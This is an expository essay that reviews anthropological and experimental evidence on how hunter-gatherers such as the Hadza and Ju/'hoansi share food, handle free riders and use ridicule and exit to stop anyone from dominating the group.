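A Hadza man's household gets more if he pursues small animals, whatever the other men do. But if all six men ignore small animals, each household gets 0.468 kg an hour, about twice the 0.230 kg it gets if they all pursue them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Hadza men regularly ignore small animals, which benefits the camp.

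The table exaggerates the dilemma over a whole day, because a man who stops for a small bird can go back to looking for impala. It also relies on men being able to keep small animals. Wood and Marlowe found that a hunter's household ate only 47% of the small prey that came into camp. Even so, 47% of 0.23 kg is about 0.11 kg, which is still more than 0.078 kg.

So feeding the family does not explain why men concentrate on large animals, and some other reward probably does. Hawkes and her colleagues infer that this reward is standing among other men. News of an unusually large kill reaches other camps with the hunter's name attached, and people soon arrive to "help eat the meat", which fits their view. The link to standing is still an inference, however, and in 2018 Stibbard-Hawkes and other researchers questioned how well hunting displays skill. Whatever the reward, the camp has plenty of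 meat to share only because the men are not trying to maximise their own household's supply.

### What Hadza people say

Few researchers had asked foragers directly why they share food. In 2019 Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues interviewed 110 Hadza adults in private. They first asked what motivated people to give food to those outside their families and let them answer in their own words. About a quarter gave answers such as "I have a good heart". Another 15% mentioned friendship or familiarity, 15% mentioned getting something back, and 12% mentioned helping people in need. Only eight answers, all from men, mentioned being asked for food.

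The researchers then showed seven pictures, each illustrating a motive for sharing, and asked people to choose the three most important. If people had picked at random, each motive would have been in the top three 43% of the time. These are the actual percentages:

| Motive for sharing | In the top three |
|---|---|
| They will share with me later | 73% |
| The food would rot | 55% |
| To show that I am generous | 50% |
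| To feed attractive men or women | 41% |
| People would complain | 30% |
| People ask for food | 28% |
| To show that I am good at getting food | 22% |

Requests and complaints ranked near the bottom of Hadza people's reasons for sharing food. This is surprising, because every member of the research team had seen Hadza people demand food successfully, and they saw it again during the study. Perhaps demands are too ordinary to mention, or people don't like to admit that they give in to complaints. Answers such as "I have a good heart" show how people like to explain their sharing, which may differ from what makes them share.

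The high ranking of reciprocity does not necessarily contradict the carcass data, because the two studies measured different things. Hawkes and her colleagues looked for repayment between particular households. The people interviewed chose the option that if they share now, others will share with them later. A person can expect that in a camp where everyone shares, without ever withholding meat from someone who failed to return it. The interviews show that people expect to benefit from sharing, which they would under either risk pooling or reciprocity.

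Displaying skill came last among the reasons for sharing, but 63% of men put it in their top three reasons for hunting. That supports part of the argument about reputation, since men could hunt large animals to show their skill and share the meat for other reasons. But 57% of men also put feeding their families in the top three, so some men hunted for both reasons.

### Dividing money in private

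Economists and anthropologists have also used games to test what people do when nobody in camp is watching. Marlowe ran such games with the Hadza in 1998 and 2002. In the second round, 111 people played in a Land Rover with covered windows, the only private place available. The stake was ten coins worth 2,000 Tanzanian shillings, about a day's wage.

In a dictator game, one player divides money with an anonymous partner, who must accept the split. The average Hadza player gave 26%, and the most common gift was nothing. In an ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The average offer was again 26% and the most common was 10%, and partners rejected 65% of offers. In a third game, an onlooker could give up some money to punish a player who had been stingy to someone else. Only 27% of onlookers said they would punish a player who gave nothing, and most could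 not see why they should.

These offers were low compared with those in other societies, even though the Hadza share food every day. In *What explains Hadza food sharing?*, Marlowe reports on the same two kinds of division game and concludes that the Hadza are less willing to share in them than people in complex societies. He attributes this to simple self-interest. In his view, people without wealth would rather keep what they have and want others to share with them. They resent a bad offer made to themselves but won't pay to defend a third person.

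This counts against strong reciprocity, the idea that people cooperate because they are ready to punish cheats even when someone else is the victim. It fits demand sharing much better, since there each person asks for his own share. In a camp of thirty or forty people, even the best hunter is often without food when someone else has some, so he gains from a custom that lets people ask. When Marlowe asked what people do about someone stingy or lazy, they usually said they move away.

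Games in which people can only give leave out much of what happens in a Hadza camp, where people also ask for things and take them. *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) describes a game played in 2019 that allowed both giving and taking. The researchers saw each of 117 Hadza adults alone, with a photograph of the participant and a face-down photograph of another person from the same camp. A coin flip decided which of the two started with eight tokens and which with four. The participant could then give tokens, take them or leave the split unchanged. Each token was worth one dried banana chip, a food the Hadza value highly (Dolan, 2026, *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*).

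Among those who started ahead, 40.9% gave something and 30% took more. Among those who started behind, about 59% took tokens, often more than they needed to make the amounts equal. The most common choice in both situations was to take everything, which people did more than 21% of the time, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. Men and younger people were more likely to give when they were ahead.

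Both groups were choosing how to split the same 12 tokens, so someone who cared only about the final split would have made the same choice from either starting point. But the split came close to equal only when participants started behind and could take. Even then, the near-equality must be mostly in the average, because many people took more than half while others took nothing. Stibbard-Hawkes says in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) that this matches real life, where people with too much face many demands for shares.

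### From the game to the camp

These results make it hard to believe that the Hadza share out of an unusually strong private wish for equality, because most of them gave nothing away when they were ahead and nobody could see them. But 40.9% gave away banana chips even then. They were not acting out of fear of complaints, so some of the sharing in camp is probably willing.

It is harder to say what does sustain the sharing, because the game removed many conditions that might. Nobody in camp could see the choice. The campmate's photograph was face down, so the participant could not tell whether the campmate was a friend or was hungry, though in interviews people gave both friendship and need as reasons for sharing. Banana chips, unlike a carcass, keep well and are easy to hide. Taking was also far easier than it is in life, because a participant could empty a campmate's pile without asking,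 and the campmate could not refuse or take some back the next day.

Smith and colleagues conclude that Hadza food sharing could continue without a private taste for fairness, for either of two reasons. People who have less may demand food from those who have more, with both sides acting out of self-interest. Or people may follow a social norm because others hold them to it. The researchers can't use the game to tell these explanations apart, because both pressures would stop working once nobody was looking. They plan to compare the same people's choices in games with their sharing in camp over time, which would be a much better test.

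For now, demand sharing backed by tolerated scrounging seems the best account of how Hadza meat moves between households. It fits hunters' lack of control over the carcass, the lack of repayment, the low offers people made in private, and how they behaved when the economic game let them take. Risk pooling explains why everyone gains from the custom over time, even if few people have it in mind when they hand over meat. Reputation may explain why hunters pursue large animals in the first place.

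Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan that hunter-gatherers are no more or less generous than other people, and that they secure equality by pressuring each other to share. Their example is therefore more useful for thinking about unequal wealth. But the pressure works because the hungry person can see the meat, knows the hunter and can sit at his fire until he gives some up. Someone who wanted a share of a data centre's earnings could do none of these things, and the owner would lose something by sharing because money, unlike meat, does not rot.

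## What happens to people who contribute little?

In a camp where anyone can ask for meat, a healthy man could stop hunting and still eat. If many men did this, the camp would soon have little meat to share. Free riding should therefore be a serious threat to demand sharing, and researchers disagree about what limits it.

Camps also fed people who could not feed themselves, such as small children and the very old. Shaming cannot make people get food if they are unable to, so camps probably had different reasons for feeding them.

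### Children, the old and the sick

In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), Wiessner describes how sharing supported people at stages of life when they could not get their own food. Grandparents, older children and other camp members helped look after children, especially those over three, so that parents could go out for food.

Old people relied mainly on their relatives and complained loudly when they let them down. Other camp members usually kept out of these quarrels, saying they did not know the other person's heart, meaning his reasons for not giving. They were more likely to join in when the neglected person was too old or disabled to make demands. Some days after people accused one man of neglecting his failing parents-in-law, he brought them meat.

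This care had limits. Old people who fell ill often accused their families of neglect, and the families, who expected this, carried on as usual. As Sahlins acknowledged, some foraging peoples killed infants and old people they could not carry. Still, every healthy adult had once been a child and could expect to grow old, so each had a selfish reason to maintain the custom. That reason is much weaker for feeding a healthy man who prefers to sit in camp.

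### What the Ju/'hoansi complained about

The best evidence on able adults comes from Wiessner's notes on 308 conversations. She recorded 152 in 1974 at Dobe and /Kae/kae in northwest Botswana, where people got at least 90% of their living from hunting and gathering. The other 156 come from 1996 and 1997, in two permanent villages in northeast Namibia where people by then got about 30% of their living from foraging.

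She set aside blocks of three or four hours and took notes on everything discussed whenever more than three people were talking. For each conversation, she recorded the subject, who took part and whether anyone praised or criticised another person. She noted who started the praise or criticism and who joined in, then followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months.

Wiessner had collected the notes for another purpose, which limits them as evidence. She took them at hours that suited her working day, did not choose villages at random, and left out conversations among people who were drunk. She worked without an interpreter but did not claim to be fluent. One offence could also set off several conversations, so the cases are not independent, and she relies on simple counts. A bigger problem for studying free riding is that notes on talk cannot show what people do silently, such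 as giving a lazy neighbour a little less.

People criticised someone in 171 of the conversations (56%) and praised someone in only 22 (7%). They praised generosity just once. Wiessner thinks this is because praise, or even a simple thank-you, would imply that sharing was a special favour, and favours create debts. Some conversations contained more than one complaint, which brings the total to 235:

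| Subject of criticism | Times raised | Share raised by three or more people together |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting relatives | 43 | 28% |
| Stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 84% |
| Showing off | 29 | 100% |
| Making trouble | 27 | 78% |
| Withdrawing from the group | 26 | 100% |
| Land and politics | 22 | 95% |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 100% |
| Sexual behaviour | 20 | 85% |
| Jealousy over possessions | 15 | 53% |

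Stinginess, greed and laziness together accounted for 32 complaints, or 14% of the total. Only 5 of these, about 2% of all complaints, were about low effort, although every camp had capable adults who produced far less than others. The other 27 were mostly about people who hid food or tried to take too much. If we add neglect of relatives and withdrawal from the group, people complained 96 times about someone giving too little or taking too much, compared with 5 times about someone working too little.

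In 1974 some families withdrew from the group by going to their summer land and letting it be known that visitors were unwelcome. In the 1990s withdrawal could mean two or three families building their huts apart from the village. People always complained about withdrawal as a group, as they did about showing off. This makes sense if the camp worried mainly about its food supply, because it would lose more food when a family of good hunters withdrew than it would by feeding an idle man.

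The Ju/'hoansi held that no adult could tell another what to do. But elders scolded young people for being lazy or showing no interest in hunting, and unmarried young adults drew more criticism than any other age group. People put up with idle adults partly because they were useful in other ways. An unproductive person might look after children, know something valuable or have good connections elsewhere. Others also had a reason to keep helping parents whose children showed promise.

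People nevertheless thought less of low producers, who also had fewer chances to marry. They had fewer partners in xaro, a system of gift exchange that gave people access to food and water up to about 150 kilometres away. An idle man could therefore eat with everyone else on an ordinary day but have fewer places to go in a drought.

Sharing also had some conditions. Women made all eight of the complaints about how someone had shared meat. The men kept quiet in public but suggested privately that they would leave the offender out after their next kill. In the 1990s, people in the village of Xamsa refused to share with a family because the wife drank and had affairs and the children were unruly. They also asked Wiessner not to give the family anything, and kept this up until the family left for town. The Ju/'hoansi could therefore impose a severe penalty, but these records show no case of them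 using it against lazy people.

### A simulation of hunters who can leave

Low regard may be enough to keep most people working, but conversations cannot show what would happen if laziness spread. One group of researchers studied that question with a computer simulation. Each agent, or simulated actor, is a family in which a man hunts meat for his wife and children. The simulation starts with 100 families, gives them 20 possible camps and runs for 1,500 years. Every day goes as follows:

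1. Each active hunter goes out with a probability of between 75% and 100%. A free rider goes out with a probability of at most 10%.
2. A hunter's chance of success is the chance that there is game near the camp, multiplied by his skill, which peaks at 0.9 at age 35, and by 0.9 for each other hunter in the camp.
3. One kill is enough to feed a family for eight days. The hunters pool their kills, and every family in camp gets an equal share, whether or not it hunted.
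4. Each family eats a day's food. Hunting uses up a further 0.8 days' worth, and moving camp uses up 0.6. Families can store at most 30 days' worth, as body fat, and die if they run out.
5. Each family averages its net gain over the last three days. If the average is below a fixed level, the family moves to another camp at random.

Well-fed families have children, who inherit their parents' willingness to hunt. A mutation rate of 0.5% turns a few hunters' children into free riders.

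An example shows why moving matters. Suppose five families share a camp where the chance of finding game is 65%, and every hunter is at his peak and hunts every day. With four hunters and one free rider, each family receives about 2.7 days' worth of food a day. After subtracting what the family eats and the energy used in hunting, a hunting family gains 0.9 days' worth a day, and the free rider gains 1.7. With two hunters and three free riders, each family receives 1.7 days' worth, so each hunting family loses 0.1 a day while each free rider gains 0.7.

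The hunters therefore leave first. The free riders then have nothing to eat and must move too. The hunters don't need to know who is lazy, and nobody has to refuse anyone food.

In the full simulation, families that did not share died out unless game was plentiful. Families that shared could survive even when a hunter succeeded on about a third of days. If these families could move, the population survived, with free riders making up about 10% of it on average. If they could not move, free riders multiplied, hunters became scarce and the whole population died out, even when there was always game near every camp. Populations mostly survived when families moved every 5 to 30 days, as most of the real foraging peoples in the researchers' comparison did.

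The simulation shows that a sharing society can survive free riders even if nobody punishes them. It is weaker evidence that moving away protects real societies from them. Simulated families live on meat alone, and their hunters kill a deer-sized animal on about a third of days, roughly ten times as often as Hawkes and her colleagues saw Hadza men kill large animals. Real families also ate plants and small game, much of which they kept for themselves, so a camp with many idle men would have run short of meat long before it starved.

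Assuming equal shares also overstates the appeal of free riding, because a successful Hadza hunter's household gets more meat than any other. The simulation's version of laziness is even less realistic. A free rider is born lazy, stays lazy when he is hungry and has lazy children, and the hunters never work less after seeing him eat without working. The simulation can therefore show how an inherited trait would spread, but not whether people would work less if they knew that others would feed them, which is the usual worry about giving people cash without a work requirement.

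The Ju/'hoansi are also an awkward case because they provide the clearest evidence that foragers tolerate low producers, yet they moved only about every 63 days, since they had to stay near wells. Even frequent moves would help hunters only if the moves changed who lived together, because a camp that moves as a whole takes its free riders along.

The settled population died out because idle families replaced the hunters who fed everyone. If machines produced the food, an extra idle family would still need to eat, but it would not reduce the supply by replacing hunters.

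### Camps that stay together

In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found that Agta people gave more in camps whose membership changed less. They scored each camp's stability from 0, if everyone had been replaced between visits, to 1, if nobody had come or gone.

The researchers first asked households in six camps, at the end of each day, who had given them food and whom they had fed, and collected 103 days of records. In three camps, households clearly tended to give to those that gave to them. These camps had an average stability score of 0.57, compared with 0.28 in the other three. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and the camps with more reciprocity had twice as many families on average, so six camps are too few to show whether reciprocity or the number of families mattered.

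The researchers then ran two games with 290 adults in 18 camps. Each player saw photographs of themselves and up to ten campmates. In the first game, the player received tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice, and could keep them or place them on the campmates' pictures. There was always one token too few for everybody to get one. In the second game, half of the campmates' pictures started with one token and the other half with two, and the player could take as many as they liked.

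On average, players kept 63% of the rice in the first game and took 65% in the second. In a model fitted to the 11 camps with stability scores, people in a camp with no turnover would give away about 68 percentage points more than people in a camp with complete turnover, and would take 66 points less. Players gave more readily to relatives and to people who also gave to them. When they took, they mainly chose people who had two tokens, and neither kinship nor reciprocity mattered much.

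These are large effects, but stable camps were also closer to town, where there were churches, schools, clinics and paid work. Stability and distance from town were so closely related that Smith and colleagues could not include both in the analysis. They think that life near town makes people settle down and that settling down changes how they share. This is plausible, but with data from 11 camps they cannot rule out that living near town affects sharing more directly.

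The simulation and the Agta results seem to conflict because simulated hunters must feed everyone in camp, so their only defence against people who contribute little is to leave. Real people who expect to stay together can choose partners and stop giving to those who never give back. Smith and colleagues cite a similar contrast among the Ache, who shared meat with the whole camp while moving through the forest but, on reservations, shared it more with people who shared with them.

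Neither the simulation nor the Agta games measured how much food low producers actually received. But reciprocity works best for people who have something to give. A stable camp could share more food overall than a less stable one and still be worse for someone who is often ill and has few relatives there.

### Does sharing depend on punishment?

Many economists and biologists believe that cooperation needs a harsher penalty than low regard. The paper *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* presents peer punishment of free riders as crucial to cooperation beyond family and small groups. Kinship and returned favours may explain why neighbours help each other, but they seem too weak to explain why strangers pay taxes or recycle.

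Laboratory experiments support this view. Players can put money into a common fund that benefits everyone, or keep their money and still benefit. When players can pay to fine those who contribute little, many do, and contributions rise.

Francesco Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts these results but doubts that they explain cooperation outside the laboratory. He found no evidence that small societies keep people contributing through punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. The Ju/'hoansi mostly punished each other verbally. Fights broke out in only 2% of cases, and nobody was seriously injured. Guala estimates that the critics' material losses were close to zero.

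Wiessner had cautiously reached a different conclusion from the same cases. She set aside quarrels between two people and looked at the 124 cases in which a group criticised someone. In 11 of them, the critics suffered lasting tension, a break in sharing or the loss of a camp member. Nobody criticised others for failing to join in, so the critics were not acting out of fear of being criticised themselves. She took this as some support for strong reciprocity, though she noted that critics also benefit from living in a peaceful camp.

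Replies to Guala accused him of taking too narrow a view of the harm punishers can suffer. People can hold a grudge for years, and an outcast may come back to make trouble. His critics also argued that if punishers risked so little, people would punish more readily. Both sides may be right. Wiessner argues that punishment would do punishers a lot of harm, and that the Ju/'hoansi limited it by joking first, having some people stay out of the criticism so that the offender still had friends, and leaving incorrigible free riders alone. None of the cases that went badly for those who criticized offenders was about sharing or free riding.

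Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, point out that a punisher may gain if the offender behaves better afterwards or if onlookers become more careful. Punishing a cheat is therefore not necessarily a sacrifice.

Revenge is a bigger problem for the laboratory evidence. Most experiments do not let players retaliate after being fined. In the few that do, Guala reports, players avenge about a quarter of the punishments, and the gain in cooperation disappears. People seem to expect retaliation in ordinary life. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes a field experiment in which strangers did not punish worse offences more, and worse offences made them more worried about retaliation.

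Guala retells a story from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull that shows how a camp can punish someone at little risk to the punishers. The Mbuti of the Congo forest hunt together, with women driving animals towards a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. Back in camp, people mocked him, and another leading man suggested that Cephu could leave if he thought himself too important to stay. The few families with Cephu could not hunt effectively on their own, so he apologised, and the others emptied his huts of meat. Later that evening, somebody brought his family food.

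Cephu had cheated, which is worse than being lazy, yet the Mbuti did not let him go hungry. The group had power over him because he needed the others in order to hunt, so he gave in.

### Enforcement beyond the camp

These informal methods worked less well once the Ju/'hoansi had settled and could easily get alcohol. Wiessner reports an enormous rise in killings between 1993 and 2003, with few consequences for the killers. The Ju/'hoansi then began to use government-supported councils of traditional leaders.

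Larger societies seem to rely more on people who are not involved in a dispute to enforce rules. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people from larger and more stratified societies were more willing to punish on behalf of someone else. This fits the Hadza games, in which most onlookers saw no reason to step in. It also makes it less likely that modern people inherited a taste for punishing strangers' offences from life in small camps.

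Garfield and colleagues searched ethnographic documents on 131 mostly non-industrial societies for four kinds of punishment. They found evidence of damage to a person's reputation more often in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food. Material penalties, such as fines, were more common in societies that stored food, perhaps because their members had more to lose. The researchers looked at offences such as adultery, food violations and cowardice in war, but did not code laziness separately. People may also have used punishments that ethnographers did not record.

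One solution for a larger group is to pay people to enforce the rules. Guala reports that between about 1200 and 1800, villages in the Italian Alps wrote charters to stop people from overusing common pasture. Guards kept a third of each fine they collected, which gave them a reason to catch offenders, and most of the fines came from outsiders.

Paying enforcers can also backfire. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found in experiments that people contributed less to others after a paid third party had punished them. They argue that punishment no longer clearly signals that the offender did wrong when the punisher profits from it. Groups did not notice the problem and kept rewarding severe punishment, which left them worse off.

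The Enga of Papua New Guinea, about 500,000 people who mostly grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs, rely more on compensation. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* analyses 333 cases that Wiessner and her colleagues observed in three village courts from 2008 onwards. Each court serves between 600 and 2,500 people. Local leaders hear both sides in front of 30 to more than 200 people and usually order the offender to compensate the victim. They did not call the police or recommend jail in any of the 333 cases.

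Relatives and neighbours then help the offender to pay. In 27 of the 42 cases the researchers followed up, the victim received more than the court had ordered, and in 10 the victim received less. Of the 116 main helpers, 39% were distant relatives or unrelated to the offender. Some were helping family or returning earlier help, while others wanted to build a reputation or end the trouble.

The Enga rarely need a court to deal with free riders. They help people who help them and stop helping those who don't. Laziness leads to a court case when it damages someone else's property, for example when an owner leaves pigs untied, hoping they will feed in a neighbour's garden. The owner must then pay for the damage, with no extra penalty for carelessness. In 3 of the 42 cases, nobody helped the offender pay because he was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender.

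The Enga courts show that public hearings and compensation can work among a couple of thousand people. They enforce repayment for harm, but they do not make anyone work or guarantee food to someone who has lost his neighbours' support. The hearings often start late, since 46% of the disputes had already involved some form of violence. Wiessner thinks the approach is hard to extend to larger groups without well-developed leadership. Helpers decide how much to pay partly from what they know about the two sides' history, which people who live far away would not know.

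## How do foragers keep anyone from rising above the rest?

The Ju/'hoansi mostly put up with idle adults, but every complaint Wiessner recorded about showing off came from several people at once. Anthropologists call this kind of pressure levelling, and one of them was the target in the best-known case. Levelling means mocking, criticising, disobeying or abandoning a person who claims to be above others.

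### The Christmas ox

During his fieldwork, Lee kept two months' worth of canned food, while the people living around the /Xai/xai waterhole (which Wiessner spells /Kae/kae) rarely had a day's supply. He did not share it because he was studying how they fed themselves, and they thought he was a miser. At the end of his fieldwork, he wanted to thank them.

In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), Richard Lee describes buying the biggest ox he could find for the !Kung's Christmas feast. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, enough to give each of the 150 expected guests at least four pounds of meat. Until the feast, people told him it was a wreck. Ben!a, a woman of sixty, asked whether he expected them to eat the horns. A Tswana cattle owner, who seemed impartial, agreed that the animal was thin. An old man who had once speared someone to death warned that so little meat would start a fight.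 Lee looked for a second animal but could not find one.

On Christmas morning the first cuts exposed a layer of fat about two inches thick, and everyone except Lee rolled about laughing. They danced and ate for two days. Afterwards a man called /gaugo explained that they treat hunters the same way. A man who has killed something big must sit quietly until someone asks about his day, then say that he is no good at hunting and saw only something tiny. The people who go out to fetch the meat complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. He has to agree, and then they carry the meat home and everyone eats.

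Lee asked Tomazo, a fine hunter, why they would insult a man who was feeding their children. Tomazo said that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that one day his pride will make him kill somebody. They call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

Lee decided he had deserved the teasing. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes cut people off for a few days when they did not cooperate. They resented his presence but dreaded his leaving. The teasing hurt his pride, but he could still refuse anyone tobacco. A Ju/'hoan hunter has no such power over the camp, because other men hunt too and nobody needs his permission to eat.

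### Splitting the credit and refusing orders

The Ju/'hoansi also make it harder for one man to claim a kill. Hunters use arrows lent by other people, and the lender of the arrow that killed the animal may divide the meat instead of the man who shot it, as Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues report in *Fiercely Egalitarian* (2025). Dividing the meat is not much of a prize. Lee saw the owners of a kill spend up to two hours arranging and rearranging piles of meat while the recipients watched, and he recorded many quarrels over real or imagined slights.

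Some people do lead, in that others go to them for advice because they are experienced, speak well or know a lot about hunting, but nobody has to follow the advice. The Ju/'hoansi use their word for "chief" as a joke, and a man can inherit the position of headman from his father and still have no authority or extra wealth.

Outsiders often want a chief to deal with. The Mbuti let one man carry messages between the band and neighbouring villagers, who may take him for the band's leader. Within the band he has little influence, and he is often also the camp clown. If he tries to use his position to gain power over the others, they ridicule him and may replace him.

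### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

Tomazo was describing a deliberate policy. Anthropologists had mostly explained equality in small societies by circumstances that produce it whatever people intend. For example, nomads cannot accumulate much, and a leader has trouble building up authority in a band whose members keep changing. In 1993 Christopher Boehm objected that many egalitarian peoples are gardeners or herders and that many stay in one place, so none of these circumstances could be a general explanation. In the article excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, he argued that egalitarian peoples all lived in small local groups and held values that condemn bossiness.

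Boehm's explanation starts with individuals who dislike being dominated. In a small community, they talk about this shared dislike and act on it together, until it becomes something like a policy. The result is still a hierarchy, but with the group on top. He called it a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the rank and file dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, as he put it in a passage in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*.

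On this view, foragers want power as much as anyone else does. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm points out that chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all live in hierarchies, and that lower-ranking animals in all three species sometimes join forces against those above them. He infers that the ancestor they share with humans did both, and that humans later extended these small alliances to the whole band. The comparison with apes makes this plausible. But Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, admits that apart from signs of group size, archaeologists have found almost no direct evidence of how ancient bands controlled their members.

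The evidence about living peoples is much better. Boehm went through reports on 48 small societies, not all of them foragers, and found people using similar sanctions against anyone who became too assertive. They run roughly from mild to severe:

1. People gossip, greet the person coldly, criticise and ridicule.
2. They openly disobey a leader who gives orders.
3. They shun the person.
4. They walk away and leave a bossy leader behind, or throw the person out.
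5. They kill the person.

Milder sanctions settle most cases. Thomson and colleagues quote an account of Mbuti ridicule that grows increasingly exaggerated until even its target laughs, which limits resentment. Among some San groups, people who ignore criticism may become so unwelcome and lonely that they leave without a fight.

Boehm's examples of killing come from several continents. In parts of Arnhem Land, Aboriginal Australians killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" for making his own deals with outsiders. A Ju/'hoan community might execute an extremely aggressive man. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they accused of sorcery, because the anthropologist who studied them did not think they were consciously targeting aggressive men.

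That exclusion keeps the survey focused on deliberate levelling, but some of the remaining cases are ambiguous. Some Inuit groups killed repeat murderers to protect their members' lives, and would probably have done so even if they had no objection to chiefs. The Yaruro case is clearer because the man's offence was political. Tomazo would have seen less difference between the two, since he thought pride led to killing.

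### What the sanctions need

Each sanction works only under certain conditions. The first is that people can act together. Boehm thinks a group has to be close to unanimous before it punishes someone, because if half the band turns on a man and his friends defend him, the fight will do more damage than he did. Gossip helps a group reach this agreement, because people can compare accounts of what happened out of sight and find out who agrees with them before anyone speaks openly.

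Weapons also limit how far anyone can rise, because a small man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a large one from a distance. Woodburn thought that this kept the Hadza equal even without much cooperation, since a man with a grievance could kill secretly and at little risk. This depends on the powerful man having no bodyguards or police. It can also lead to many deaths. According to a summary of Boehm's work from SIUE, an American university, the combination of deadly weapons and no strong leaders can make killings in these societies as common as in some American inner cities, usually over adultery or revenge.

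The last condition is that nobody can withhold food. If every adult can hunt or gather and find materials for tools, anyone can easily leave a bossy leader. Woodburn wrote that a Hadza who changes camp loses no property and gives up no important interest. Exit, or leaving a group or relationship that has become a bad deal, protects the person who goes and limits what a leader can demand from those who stay.

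Thomson and colleagues found signs that levelling weakens when people own the sources of food. They searched a large ethnographic archive for paragraphs on leadership, wealth and social control among four African foraging peoples, and kept 543 that mentioned at least one mechanism relevant to equality. Three of the peoples live mostly by immediate returns. The fourth, the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania, are closer to a delayed-return society. Okiek men inherit beehives and family rights to honey from particular tracts of forest.

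| People | Paragraphs | Mention moving between camps | Mention norms and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 160 | 24% | 72% |
| Hadza | 33 | 48% | 48% |
| San | 307 | 30% | 45% |
| Okiek | 43 | 5% | 30% |

These percentages reflect what ethnographers chose to write about, and some rest on very few paragraphs, such as the 5% for the Okiek, which represents two. One delayed-return people also can't establish a general rule. But the ethnographers' descriptions agree with the percentages. Okiek elders and initiated men settle disputes in councils, and one ethnographer thought their honey rights served mainly to control people. Someone who can keep others away from the honey has power over them that mockery doesn't remove, much as Lee had with his tobacco.

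The researchers began with 73 foraging cultures from around the world. They narrowed the study to African peoples partly because the first 400 paragraphs they read described hierarchy more often than equality. Their search terms, which included "social stratification", may have biased the results toward hierarchy. Even so, the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi can't be taken to represent foragers in general.

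### Equality or self-interest?

Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and Chris von Rueden, who both worked on the African comparison, have since argued that even the most egalitarian peoples are less equal than the word suggests. In their 2025 review, *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, they found that such societies are often unequal in seven areas: bodily capacities, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, wealth and land rights, and reproduction. They also found that people in these societies do not consistently prefer equal outcomes, which agrees with how the Hadza played the token game in private.

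Under one proposed definition, a society is egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own status, autonomy (freedom from other people's control) and access to resources. The definition does not mention equality. A woman who demands meat wants to eat, and a man who mocks a braggart does not want to be his inferior. If enough people defend their own interests like this, nobody gets far ahead, even though nobody was aiming for equality.

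This view is close to Boehm's. He also began with people who dislike being dominated, and wrote that one could call this love of autonomy. But he thinks that bands then develop shared ideals and care about the quality of their common life, so that their sanctions go beyond each member's self-interest, while Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden emphasize individual motives. The token game supports their view when it comes to food, but it can't settle the question for levelling, because nobody in the game could boast or give orders. Tomazo's talk of making a proud man gentle also sounds like concern for the whole camp as well as for himself.

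The new definition explains well why equality can disappear when circumstances change, even if people's motives stay the same. Its weak point is the word "most", because a society could meet the definition while dominating a minority. The definition was written for small societies, but it might even fit a rich country where most people have enough to live on, some standing among their friends and the freedom to change jobs, however much the country's billionaires own.

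In *Are Humans Egalitarian?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson uses the same evidence to dispute the argument that humans evolved to be equal, that modern inequality therefore makes us unhappy, and that governments should redistribute more. He argues that people shared and mocked for reasons other than reducing inequality, that each practice reduced only a few kinds of it, and that societies differed greatly in which practices they had. He concludes that humans have no general moral norm of equality.

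So far this follows fairly closely from the review, and Boehm, who thought people are naturally inclined to hierarchy, would have accepted much of it. Hanson then suggests that these practices are probably no longer adaptive, because our recent ancestors dropped them, and that we have no concrete reason to expect a revival to help. This argument is much weaker. A practice can disappear because rulers with soldiers and grain stores suppressed it, and a practice that helps a society grow or conquer its neighbours may be bad for most of its members. Hanson is right that the forager record does not show that redistribution would make modern people happier, but most arguments for redistribution do not depend on human nature being egalitarian.

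Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan that overreacting to the myth of the noble savage had led some writers, including David Graeber and David Wengrow, to dismiss the idea of egalitarian societies altogether, which he thinks is a mistake. He and von Rueden still say that many of these peoples live in relative equality, according to Baylor University.

### Women and the young

Boehm's claim about equality is mainly about adult men. He wrote that mobile bands are uniformly egalitarian "with respect to relations among adult males", and he set aside domination within families. A wife or a teenager could therefore live under someone else's control in a band he counted as egalitarian.

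In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on the review, Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) argue that the review's new definition has a related problem. Anyone may be able to leave a bad camp, but a mother with small children and few relatives elsewhere will find it harder than a single man. Everyone may be able to join a discussion, but age, sex, family ties and recognised expertise can still decide whose words count. These disadvantages can combine, so a person's whole position matters, not sex or age alone. Meliou and Ramoglou present no new fieldwork, and the review had already listed gender and age among its seven areas, but they usefully ask who can actually use each protection.

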